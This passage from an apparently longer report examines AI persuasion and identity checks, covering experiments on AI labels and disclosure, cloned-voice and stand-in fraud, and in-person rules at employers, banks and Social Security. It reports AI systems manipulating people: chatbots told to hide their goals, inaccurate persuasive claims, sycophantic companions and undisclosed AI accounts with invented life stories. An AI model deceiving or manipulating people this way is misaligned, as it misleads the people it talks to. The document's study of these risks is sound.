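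This fits the design, which requires a person to stand behind each visit but does not check who is reading. A ban on delegation would also be hard to enforce. Every browser is a program, and a token carries no information about what is using the browser. To find out, a site would have to monitor Alice closely, which would undermine the privacy the tokens are meant to protect.

The drawback is that a site can't distinguish a valid token that Alice gave to her assistant from one that a fraudster rented, even though Porcelli counts people who rent out their tokens as adversaries.

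Other systems make delegation visible. Porcelli cites extensions to common login standards that let people authorize an agent, restrict what it can do and remain accountable for it. For example, the chief financial officer could let an agent pay existing suppliers up to $5,000, and the bank would reject the agent's order to send $400,000 to a new account. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also launched tools for banks in October 2026 that include checks on AI agents.

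Limits on spending don't limit persuasion. An agent that may only send messages could still convince the finance officer to make the payment.

### What a stand-in adds

Defenders of the third premise can reply that a human between the AI and its target provides safeguards that a cloned voice on the phone does not, even if the AI chooses every word. A stand-in has a conscience and might refuse to say something cruel or false. Afterward, the police can question the stand-in as a witness, and a court can hold them liable.

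The reply is fairly strong for the sales manager with the earpiece. If the AI generates a false claim about the invoice, the manager may recognize it and stay silent. Being in the room may help too, since people find it harder to hurt someone who is close by. In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were less willing to give someone what they believed were electric shocks when that person was in the same room. The manager also has a job to lose, and the finance officer's company can sue the manager's employer.

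But a stand-in's conscience is useful only if they think about the words they are speaking. Gillespie and Corti's expert shadowers found long conversations easy because they didn't have to think about what to say. Someone who speaks this way could tell a lie before noticing that it was one. A prompt of one to three words is safer in this respect because the speaker has to build the sentence, and so has to understand it.

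The reply is much weaker when the stand-in doesn't know the purpose of the job. Suppose a fraudster hires someone to visit the finance officer, give their real name and repeat what they hear, supposedly to test the company's customer service. The visitor sees no moral reason to refuse. If the fraudster used a false name and hired them through a website, the visitor may have little to tell the police. Criminal fraud generally requires an intent to deceive, so the visitor may not have committed a crime. They are also unlikely to be able to repay the $400,000.

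Stand-ins are also cheaper to hire when they don't know about the fraud. If avoiding arrest is again worth $50,000, someone who knows that a job carries a 10% chance of arrest would want at least $5,000. Someone who thinks the job is harmless might accept $25, the median payment that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman.ai. The threat of punishment therefore deters people who understand the fraud, but a fraudster can get around this by hiring people who don't.

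People who sincerely believe what a machine has told them pose a different problem. A chief financial officer whom a chatbot has convinced to make a bad payment has a clear conscience. They are easy to find and may lose their job over the payment, but this doesn't prevent the mistake, because they expect it to turn out well.

The finance officer can bring the third premise closer to true by asking visitors to vouch for the facts as well as for themselves. The officer could ask the sales manager to take out any earpiece, explain how they know the invoice is unpaid, and sign a statement that they have checked it. A hired visitor would struggle to give the explanation, and a dishonest manager would have to put a lie in writing. Someone who sincerely believes the invoice is unpaid might still sign, so the officer should also compare the invoice with the company's own records.

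## Persuasion by an AI that is known to be an AI

If the finance officer notices the sales manager's earpiece, the officer learns that an AI wrote the case for paying. This protects the company only if it makes the case less convincing. The first premise of the defense is that much AI persuasion works because people are wrong about who or what is speaking, so such persuasion should weaken once they find out.

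Researchers can measure how much of an AI's persuasive effect depends on people mistaking it for a human by giving everyone the same message and varying what they believe about its source. If the message moves opinions by M points when people think a human wrote it and by K points when they know an AI did, the mistake accounts for (M − K)/M of the effect. For example, if the message moves opinions by 10 points in the first case and 8 in the second, the mistake accounts for a fifth of the effect. Revealing that the source is an AI would leave the other four-fifths in place among people who keep listening.

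### How strongly AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models tried to change British adults' views on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. A typical conversation moved them about nine points toward the model's side, compared with people who had no conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, around 40% of the effect remained a month later.

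The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. But about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

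In their later comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. They also gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen to 1.9 points. The researchers also repeated the donation test about four and a half months after the first and found no clear effect.

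AI can also mislead people who have a reason to be careful. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them toward an assigned answer. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 46% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader and 35% of the time with a human.

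Most of this evidence comes from text, but *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 also persuaded people in spoken conversations, in a test with only 24 people. In the study's text conversations, about half of the participants barely changed their views, so an average can hide a large effect on some people and almost none on others.

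Liu's quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and participants in Hackenburg's comparison with debaters were not told even that. There, people rated an AI limited to human speed and message length as more human-like than the unrestricted AI, but it was about four points less persuasive, so seeming more human did not make up for saying less.

American voters provide a clearer case, because they knew they were talking to an AI. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reported that the conversations still raised support for the AI's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that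 about a third of this effect lasted a month. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than ten points, probably because voters had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics.

### Changing only the label

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

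The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. They moved opinions about one point less with an AI label than with a human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points less persuasion to 0.8 points more, so mistaking the AI for a human could account for as much as 30% of the effect or for none of it. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. Older people, however, responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

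Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested a conversation instead of a single message. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which they introduced as either an AI or an "expert." Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because only 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a human afterward, and 21% suspected an AI.

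Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot from a campaign that supported it. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one.

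Almost no participants learned anything from the label, because 98% to 99% recognized the chatbot even without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about labeling an obvious chatbot, but poor evidence about telling people that what they took for a human is an AI.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Seeing the instructions halved the effect, to 6.3 points, whereas the label alone had made no difference. Participants in this group also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

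### When disclosure does weaken persuasion

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the premise. The researchers recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To support the deception, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

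Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought the AI was a human and by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would be more open with a machine. By the formula above, mistaking the AI for a human accounted for about 45% of the effect.

That figure may be too high. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most trusting participants in that group. The share would fall to about 36% if those 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, and to about 19% if none of them had changed their minds.

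Ballot's participants also considered the supposed human more neutral than the AI, and this seemed to explain much of the difference. A student or trainee social worker has no obvious stake in the argument. A human who worked for a vaccine manufacturer might have done worse than the chatbot.

People who know they are talking to an AI can be less persuaded by it if they doubt its neutrality. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Warned participants kept talking but argued more.

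| Experiment | Comparison | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human label or AI label | About 1 point less with the AI label, possibly by chance |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" or AI | No clear difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label or AI label | 12.6 or 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label or AI label with instructions | 12.6 or 6.3 points |
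| Ballot and colleagues | Supposed human or AI | About 13 or 7 points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No warning or warning of bias | 1.20 or 0.86 points on a five-point scale |

Disclosure seems to matter most when it gives people new information about the speaker's motives. If the company's software assistant recommends paying the supplier today, the finance officer learns nothing about its motives from an "AI" badge. Learning that the supplier pays the software's maker a commission would give the officer a reason to check the recommendation. A passport or personhood credential doesn't contain that information. The operator would have to disclose it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warned that operators could mislead people unless the disclosures were binding and open to audit.

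Ballot and colleagues suggested that people pay more attention to the source when a subject affects them personally, as health does. They also thought that people may have grown warier of chatbots since Boissin's experiment.

Some apparent disagreements arise because researchers measure different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds. Other experiments measure trust in a person. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, though their arguments may be just as convincing as before.

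Labels might also have more effect in an inbox or a shop than in a survey. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect," in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of AI and human work. Participants in Gallegos's experiment read only one message, so they had nothing to compare it with.

A few people dismiss an AI because it is an AI. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of an earlier chatbot experiment on conspiracy theories. Some participants considered the chatbot naive, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows."

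### Companions that people return to

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend or partner, often for months. Its users know that it is software and come back anyway, so they would learn nothing from proof that it isn't human. Wardle and colleagues noted that people can respond socially to a machine, and trust it more as a result, even when they are fully aware of what it is.

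*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI, one that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. A basic AI label had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Explicit warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their stated likelihood of returning to it, but did not reduce its influence. The warnings also did not reduce people's sense that the AI understood and cared about them, which may be why lonely people return.

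It is much less certain whether a long relationship makes an AI more persuasive. In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues suggested that people complied less once they saw that the AI was unreliable. Users of a companion AI have fewer chances to notice mistakes, because nobody marks its advice about a quarrel with a sister as right or wrong. But the chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed those views, so frequent contact may not be enough by itself.

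An identity check might make an AI companion more persuasive. Suppose a new owner buys the service and has the companion recommend expensive loans, but keeps its name, voice and memories of the user. A check would accurately confirm that it was the same companion, which would reassure the user just when they had reason to be wary. The user needs to know who now controls the companion and who pays for its recommendations.

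### What the experiments leave out

Defenders of verification can reply that these experiments mostly measure the kind of persuasion in which identity matters least. Strangers discussed public policy in paid surveys, and most participants lost nothing by changing their minds. The chatbots relied on facts and arguments, which people can consider without knowing who supplied them.

The caller on Friday afternoon offers almost no argument and relies on the chief financial officer's authority. K is therefore close to zero, and the mistake accounts for nearly the whole effect. The same is true when a false tax official demands a payment, or when a caller uses a clone of a son's voice to ask for bail. The mother sends the money because she believes she is helping her son, and she would have no reason to send it if she knew the caller was a machine.

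Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, citing evidence that messages between friends can be unusually effective. Their donation experiment also put only £1 at stake, and an AI's ability to persuade someone to give 21 pence more to charity does not show that it can persuade a stranger to wire $400,000.

Disclosure may also stop some conversations from starting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, but people outside a study can close the window immediately. If half the people who would talk to a human refused to talk to an AI, disclosure would halve the total persuasion even if it had no effect on those who stayed. This would help against unwanted calls and messages, but much less against assistants and companions, because people start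 those conversations themselves.

The reply is convincing for requests that depend on authority or affection, but not for political arguments, product recommendations or everyday advice, where an AI can be persuasive without pretending to be anyone.

### How much the premise covers

The first premise is almost entirely true when an AI poses as someone the target knows. It is mostly true of fake crowds, although a good argument in a fake review could still persuade someone who knew that one operator had written all the reviews. The undisclosed accounts on Reddit may also have succeeded partly because of their arguments and partly because of their invented life stories.

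The premise is only partly true when an AI speaks through a real person. An identity check doesn't reveal who chose the sales manager's words. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that a factual argument would keep most of its persuasive effect even if the officer discovered the earpiece. If the real chief financial officer sincerely repeats a chatbot's advice, the officer listening may be wrong about where the idea came from but is right that the executive believes it.

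Verifying that a speaker is human doesn't help when people already know they are talking to an AI. They may still be wrong about its aims, as the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study were until they saw the AI's instructions, but no proof of personhood or identity would correct that mistake.

The premise therefore covers two of the four ways an AI can persuade and part of a third, but nobody has measured what share of the harm it covers. Companies and police can count the money lost to a cloned voice, but if a chatbot openly moved a million voters by two points, no victim would have a loss to report.

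## Rules that require people to appear in person

Proof of identity can expose a false executive or a fake crowd only if someone asks for it. The fourth premise of the defense is that people do ask when it matters, even when a caller discourages them by demanding speed and secrecy. An institution can make the check mandatory so that it doesn't depend on the judgment of one tired employee. Employers have required job applicants to appear in person, which puts the burden on the person trying to persuade. Banks have required the same of customers before releasing their savings, but that burden may fall on someone a fraudster has already persuaded.

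### Interviews return to the office

In a video interview, an applicant can read out a chatbot's answers from a screen the interviewer can't see. *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (Axios, 2025) reported that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring. Google requires at least one round in person, and McKinsey asks its hiring managers to schedule at least one in-person meeting (Shibu, 2025, *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*).

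In Britain, 92% of employers surveyed suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants in 2026, up from 78% in 2024, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *Graduate jobs stabilise, but AI use disrupts recruitment* (2026). In the same survey, 66% reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). These figures are shares of employers rather than applicants, so the 92% includes any employer that suspected even one applicant among thousands.

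Suspicion also hurts honest applicants. A Manchester recruiter told Tech Times UK that the signs of a hidden chatbot are pauses, very formal language and stock phrases such as "That's a good question", all of which nervous people produce without help. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. Meeting in person would have corrected that mistake, but British employers now receive 141 applications for each graduate job, so an employer that meets five applicants still has to reject the other 136 without meeting them.

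Many job applicants seem willing to travel for an interview. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 62% said they were more likely to apply for a job if the employer required in-person interviews. In another survey, only half trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate (Gartner, 2025), so visiting a real office may also reassure them.

No employer appears to have published a comparison of its bad hires before and after requiring interviews in person. Meeting in person makes it harder for an applicant to read from a hidden screen, but the applicant could still wear an earpiece. Interviewing in person also takes time. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers surveyed by the hiring software company Greenhouse had added an extra interview with a human, which slowed hiring.

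### A stand-in at the drug test

North Korea's government earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 such attempts since April 2024, and the number was rising by an average of 27% a quarter, according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025). At that rate, the number would be 2.6 times as high after a year.

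In January, the FBI (2025) advised employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person. In a July update, the FBI (2025) recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting to confirm an applicant's identity and location. Employers who had to rely on video could ask the applicant to point the camera out of a window, or to wave a hand in front of their face, which might disrupt a deepfake.

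Some of these workers had already passed the drug test by having someone else take it. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by three Americans, Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, who had lent their identities to IT workers overseas between 2019 and 2022. They kept the employers' laptops at home and installed software that let the workers use the machines remotely. Salazar and Travis also went to drug tests in the workers' place.

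If the two men attended under their own names, even a perfect identity check would have passed them, because their faces would have matched their documents and they were in the United States. The lie was about who would do the job, and nothing linked the men who took the test to the person who later typed on the laptop.

Their help cost the scheme little. Travis, a serving soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, Salazar at least $4,500 and Phagnasay at least $3,450. These amounts add up to a little under 5% of the roughly $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries, and they also covered the use of the three men's homes and names. The drug test forced the scheme to rely on people whom American police could arrest, but the three pleaded guilty only three years after the scheme ended.

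An employer can close this gap by checking that the person who appeared in person is the one doing the work. The FBI suggested keeping images of new hires to compare with later meetings, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the job. Amazon caught one impostor through a slight delay in the keystrokes on a company laptop. Unlike a one-time drug test, that check continued after hiring.

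The security firm Huntress confirmed five cases of workers linked to North Korea in 2026, some of them in sales and healthcare (Paganini, 2026, *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies*). In July 2026, an FBI official disclosed that one such worker had been doing remote contract work inside a US federal agency (Critical Start, *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*).

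### Savings that a customer can't release online

Singapore's three big local banks launched Money Lock in November 2023. Customers choose an amount to lock, and nobody can then transfer it online, not even a thief with the customer's password. To unlock the money, customers must use a physical card at a cash machine or visit a branch, according to Magzter's *Why Singaporeans Are Okay With Locking Away Over 4B of Their Money*.

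Under Hong Kong's version, Money Safe, customers who want their money back have to pass a check, typically in person at a branch, and then wait, according to China Daily (2025). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Requirements on “Money Safe” Protection* (2024) required banks to provide it to ordinary retail customers and to consider it for others, such as private banking clients. Hang Seng Bank first tried an interim version with customers aged 65 and over, Fintech News Hong Kong reported.

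| | Money Lock (Singapore) | Money Safe (Hong Kong) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2023 | All 28 retail banks by the end of 2025 |
| How customers release the money | A cash machine and card, or a branch | A face-to-face check, then a wait |
| Customers | 181,000 by October 31, 2024 | 3,200 by December 15, 2025, before the full launch |
| Money protected | S$15.8 billion | HK$1.6 billion |
| Average per customer | About S$87,000 | HK$500,000 |

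The Singapore totals come from Connected to India's *Over 180,000 Singaporeans used ‘money lock’ feature* and the Hong Kong totals from The Standard's *Money Safe to fully launch in retail banks this year*. Both schemes are voluntary, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024) had no plans to make the lock compulsory. About 3% of Singapore's population had signed up within a year. Customers under 50 made up 56% of users there in early 2024, according to the Authority.

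Voluntary locks fit the fourth premise better than they first seem to, because customers don't have to remember to be suspicious during a fraudulent call. They made the decision months earlier, when nobody was rushing them. But the people who sign up may be the careful ones, who were already less likely to lose their savings.

There is very little evidence on losses. In early 2024, when customers had set up about 61,000 accounts, Singapore's authorities had received no reports of phishing or malware scams involving locked money, according to Caproasia. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases there would have been without the lock. If thieves would have robbed one in 5,000 of these customers by then, we would expect about 12 cases, and finding none would be strong evidence that the lock worked. If the rate was one in 60,000, we would expect about one case, and there would be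 a better than one in three chance of finding none even if the lock did nothing.

The terms "phishing" and "malware" cover thieves who break into an account, but not customers who unlock the money themselves because they believe a fraudster's story. A cash machine dispenses money to a deceived customer just as it does to anyone else.

### Victims who lie to the clerk, and couriers at the door

A deceived customer who goes to a branch may unknowingly be working for the fraudster. The caller might say that the bank's own staff are under investigation, so the customer must tell the clerk that the money is for a new roof. The customer then has genuine documents, owns the account and believes the lie serves a good cause.

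The journalist Charlotte Cowles wrote in *The Cut* in February 2024 about asking a bank teller for $50,000 in cash while a scammer listened through the phone in her pocket. The man, posing as a CIA agent, had convinced her that criminals were using her identity. The teller handed over the money with a sheet of paper warning about scams. Cowles put the cash in a shoebox and gave it to a stranger in a car outside her home.

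Clerks will have trouble catching this kind of lie by listening. People missed just over half of the lies in Bond and DePaulo's review, and a clerk has an added reason to approve the withdrawal, since nearly everyone who makes a large one is entitled to the money. A clerk can do better by asking for evidence that a third party can confirm. If the money is for a roof, the customer should have a quote, and the clerk can call the roofer.

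Fraudsters who can't get a victim's money online can also get around an in-person rule by sending a courier to collect cash, gold or a bank card. In January 2024, the FBI warned that victims had lost more than $55 million between May and December 2023 to schemes that used couriers. A victim who is expecting a government agent may see the courier's visit as confirmation that the request is genuine.

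Couriers may know as little about a fraud as its victims do. In March 2024, an 81-year-old man in Ohio shot and killed an Uber driver who had come to his house to collect a package. Fraudsters had threatened him by phone and booked her for the pickup, and she appears not to have known what it was for. The need to appear in person had led the fraudsters to send an innocent stand-in, and the man treated her as the criminal.

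### What the trip to the branch adds

Requiring a customer to visit a bank branch protects against fraud in several ways. The customer has to show a card or their face, which stops a thief who has only a password. The visit also takes time and puts the customer in front of someone the fraudster has not persuaded. Only the card or face check verifies the customer's identity, and a customer who has been deceived will still pass it.

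A delay helps because a fraudster's story is usually most convincing during the call. A customer who has to wait until the next day may mention the payment to a daughter or look up the number that called. The clerk can also help by asking an obvious question that the caller has kept the customer from considering. Hong Kong's face-to-face check is meant to make customers pause and reassess, according to RegTech Analyst's *Hong Kong banks roll out Money Safe anti-scam service*.

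A bank could hold a large transfer for a day and have a trained employee question the customer by phone, without requiring a branch visit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that under a branch rule a clerk's questions stop 30 of every 100 deceived customers and a day's wait stops 40% of the rest, for a total of 58. If the same questions stop only 25 by phone and the wait again stops 40% of the rest, the total is 55. In this example, requiring presence protects three more customers, but someone who compared the branch rule with no rule at all would credit presence with all 58.

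Requiring a branch visit could also help staff interrupt a fraudster's coaching. A clerk can notice that a customer is on a call, take them into a private room and ask them to hang up. If the bank interviews the customer by phone instead, the fraudster can coach them between or during the bank's calls. Banks could measure the difference by randomly assigning customers who request large transfers to a branch visit, a phone interview with a wait, or a wait alone, then comparing how many in each group later report fraud.

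A waiting period is also much less useful against some frauds. In June 2025, Singapore police recorded over 600 cases linked to fake shop listings on social media that required advance payment, according to IBS Intelligence's *GXS Bank launches Money Lock to protect savings from scams*. Buyers make these purchases with money they keep for everyday spending, and a bank would soon lose its customers if it held every small payment for a day.

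### Cheaper checks

Most of the situations in which someone might demand a visit allow a cheaper check.

| Check | What people need beforehand | Time it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back | A number from their own records | Minutes | A thief controls the number, or the real person is mistaken |
| Family code word | A word agreed in private | Seconds | Someone forgets it or gives it away |
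| Second approver | A colleague or relative who is free to refuse | Minutes to hours | The second person trusts the first instead of checking |
| Introduction by a mutual contact | Someone both sides know | Hours to days | The contact has been deceived too |
| Visit in person | Nothing, if the visitor is familiar | Hours to days | The visitor is a stand-in or believes a false story |

When a finance officer gets a suspicious message that appears to come from an executive, the best substitute for meeting in person is to call the executive back. The officer must take the number from company records, not from the message. Calling back works while the executive is abroad, and a perfect voice clone doesn't help a fraudster who doesn't also control the executive's phone line.

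A family code word can help a mother who hears a clone of her son's voice asking for bail. It serves the same purpose as the Ferrari executive's question, but the family agrees on it in advance, so she doesn't have to think of a question while she is frightened. She has to ask for the word without hinting at it, and the family needs a new one once anyone has said it to a stranger. Her real son might forget the word in a police station, so if the caller gets it wrong, she should hang up and call her son's number rather than refuse to help.

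Of the cheap checks in the table, only a second approver can help when the first person sincerely believes a lie. The benefit depends on how independently the two approvers judge the request. Suppose each would catch half of all false requests. If they check separately, a quarter of false requests get past both. If the second approver goes along with the first four times out of five, 45% get through, hardly better than the 50% with one approver. A retired customer could nominate his daughter to approve large transfers, but she would need to speak to him before agreeing.

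An introduction helps people who have never met and have no trusted phone number for each other. Nieman Reports' *A Source Thought I Was a Bot* describes a freelance reporter whose emails a source repeatedly left unanswered, suspecting a scam. The source replied after a mutual contact, who had met the reporter in person, confirmed that the reporter was real. That earlier meeting made a new one unnecessary. Such a contact should also pass on the reporter's address or phone number, because a fraudster can use a real reporter's name.

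The reporter also began offering sources a short conversation before any interview, and more of them replied. But the approach was slow, and vouching becomes less reliable as the chain of contacts gets longer. If each person in a chain is right about the next 95% of the time, three judgments in a row will all be correct about 86% of the time.

### Social Security's plan for its offices

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to roughly 75 million people, tried to make some of them prove their identity in person. In March 2025, it announced that people who couldn't do so through an online account would have to visit an office to apply for benefits or change the bank account that received them. This would stop a fraudster from doing either by posing as a pensioner over the phone. NIST's guidelines require people to appear in person only at the highest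 level of identity proofing.

The agency estimated that ending phone service would send 75,000 to 85,000 more people to its offices each week. That is more than 4 million a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits*. The center, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the plan, counted what those visits would involve:

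- About 6 million older people lived more than a 45-mile round trip from an office. In North Dakota, 13,000 faced a round trip of over 180 miles.
- Alaska had three offices, and some communities had no road to any of them.
- More than 6 million older people didn't drive, and nearly 8 million had a medical condition or disability that made travel difficult.
- Most visits needed an appointment, and over 60% of people waited more than 28 days for one.

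The agency had no online application for survivors' benefits, so a widow would have had to visit an office soon after her husband's death. Children couldn't have online accounts, so a parent would have had to visit an office for them.

The agency retreated in stages. On March 26, it exempted applications for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). On April 12, two days before the rule was due to start, it said people could make every type of claim by phone, according to TheTaxBook's *SSA Gets Rid of its No Phone Policy*. A White House official told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that new technology let the agency check all phone claims for fraud. Biometric Update's *SSA reverses in-person identity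 verification course again* instead emphasized public outcry and political pressure.

Under the replacement policy, the agency held phone claims for three days while it checked for fraud, and retirement claim processing slowed by 25%. It found two claims out of more than 110,000 that were probably fraudulent, then changed the policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). That is about 165,000 days of waiting for each suspected fraud. The checks may have missed or deterred some fraud, so the true rate could have been higher. Even so, a delay is much harder to justify for every pension claim than for a rare transfer of someone's life savings.

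Tighter rules remained for people who wanted to change where their benefits went. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reported that the agency expected half of those it had served by phone to fail the new requirements. The center's *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel* estimated that this would result in over 1.93 million extra trips and more than a million hours of travel a year.

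Fraudsters had redirected the payments of fewer than 7,000 people in 2023, so the rule required at least 275 trips for each victim. If each visit cost $25, an illustrative figure, the trips would cost about $48 million a year. Losses from redirected payments were below $150 million, and most of the frauds did not begin with a phone call. If phone frauds were of average size, stopping all of them would save less than $75 million. The rule could therefore pay for itself only if losses were close to that ceiling, and the agency could already recover some of the money. The agency would also have needed staff to meet the visitors.

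At least 7,000 Social Security Administration employees had lost their jobs, according to The Business Journal. By December 2025, nine months after demanding more office visits, the agency was planning to cut them from more than 31 million a year to no more than 15 million and to move people online, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025).

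An agency that requires people to appear in person can count the false claims it stops, but it may have no record of some people the rule harms, such as a widow who gives up on her claim because she can't reach an office.
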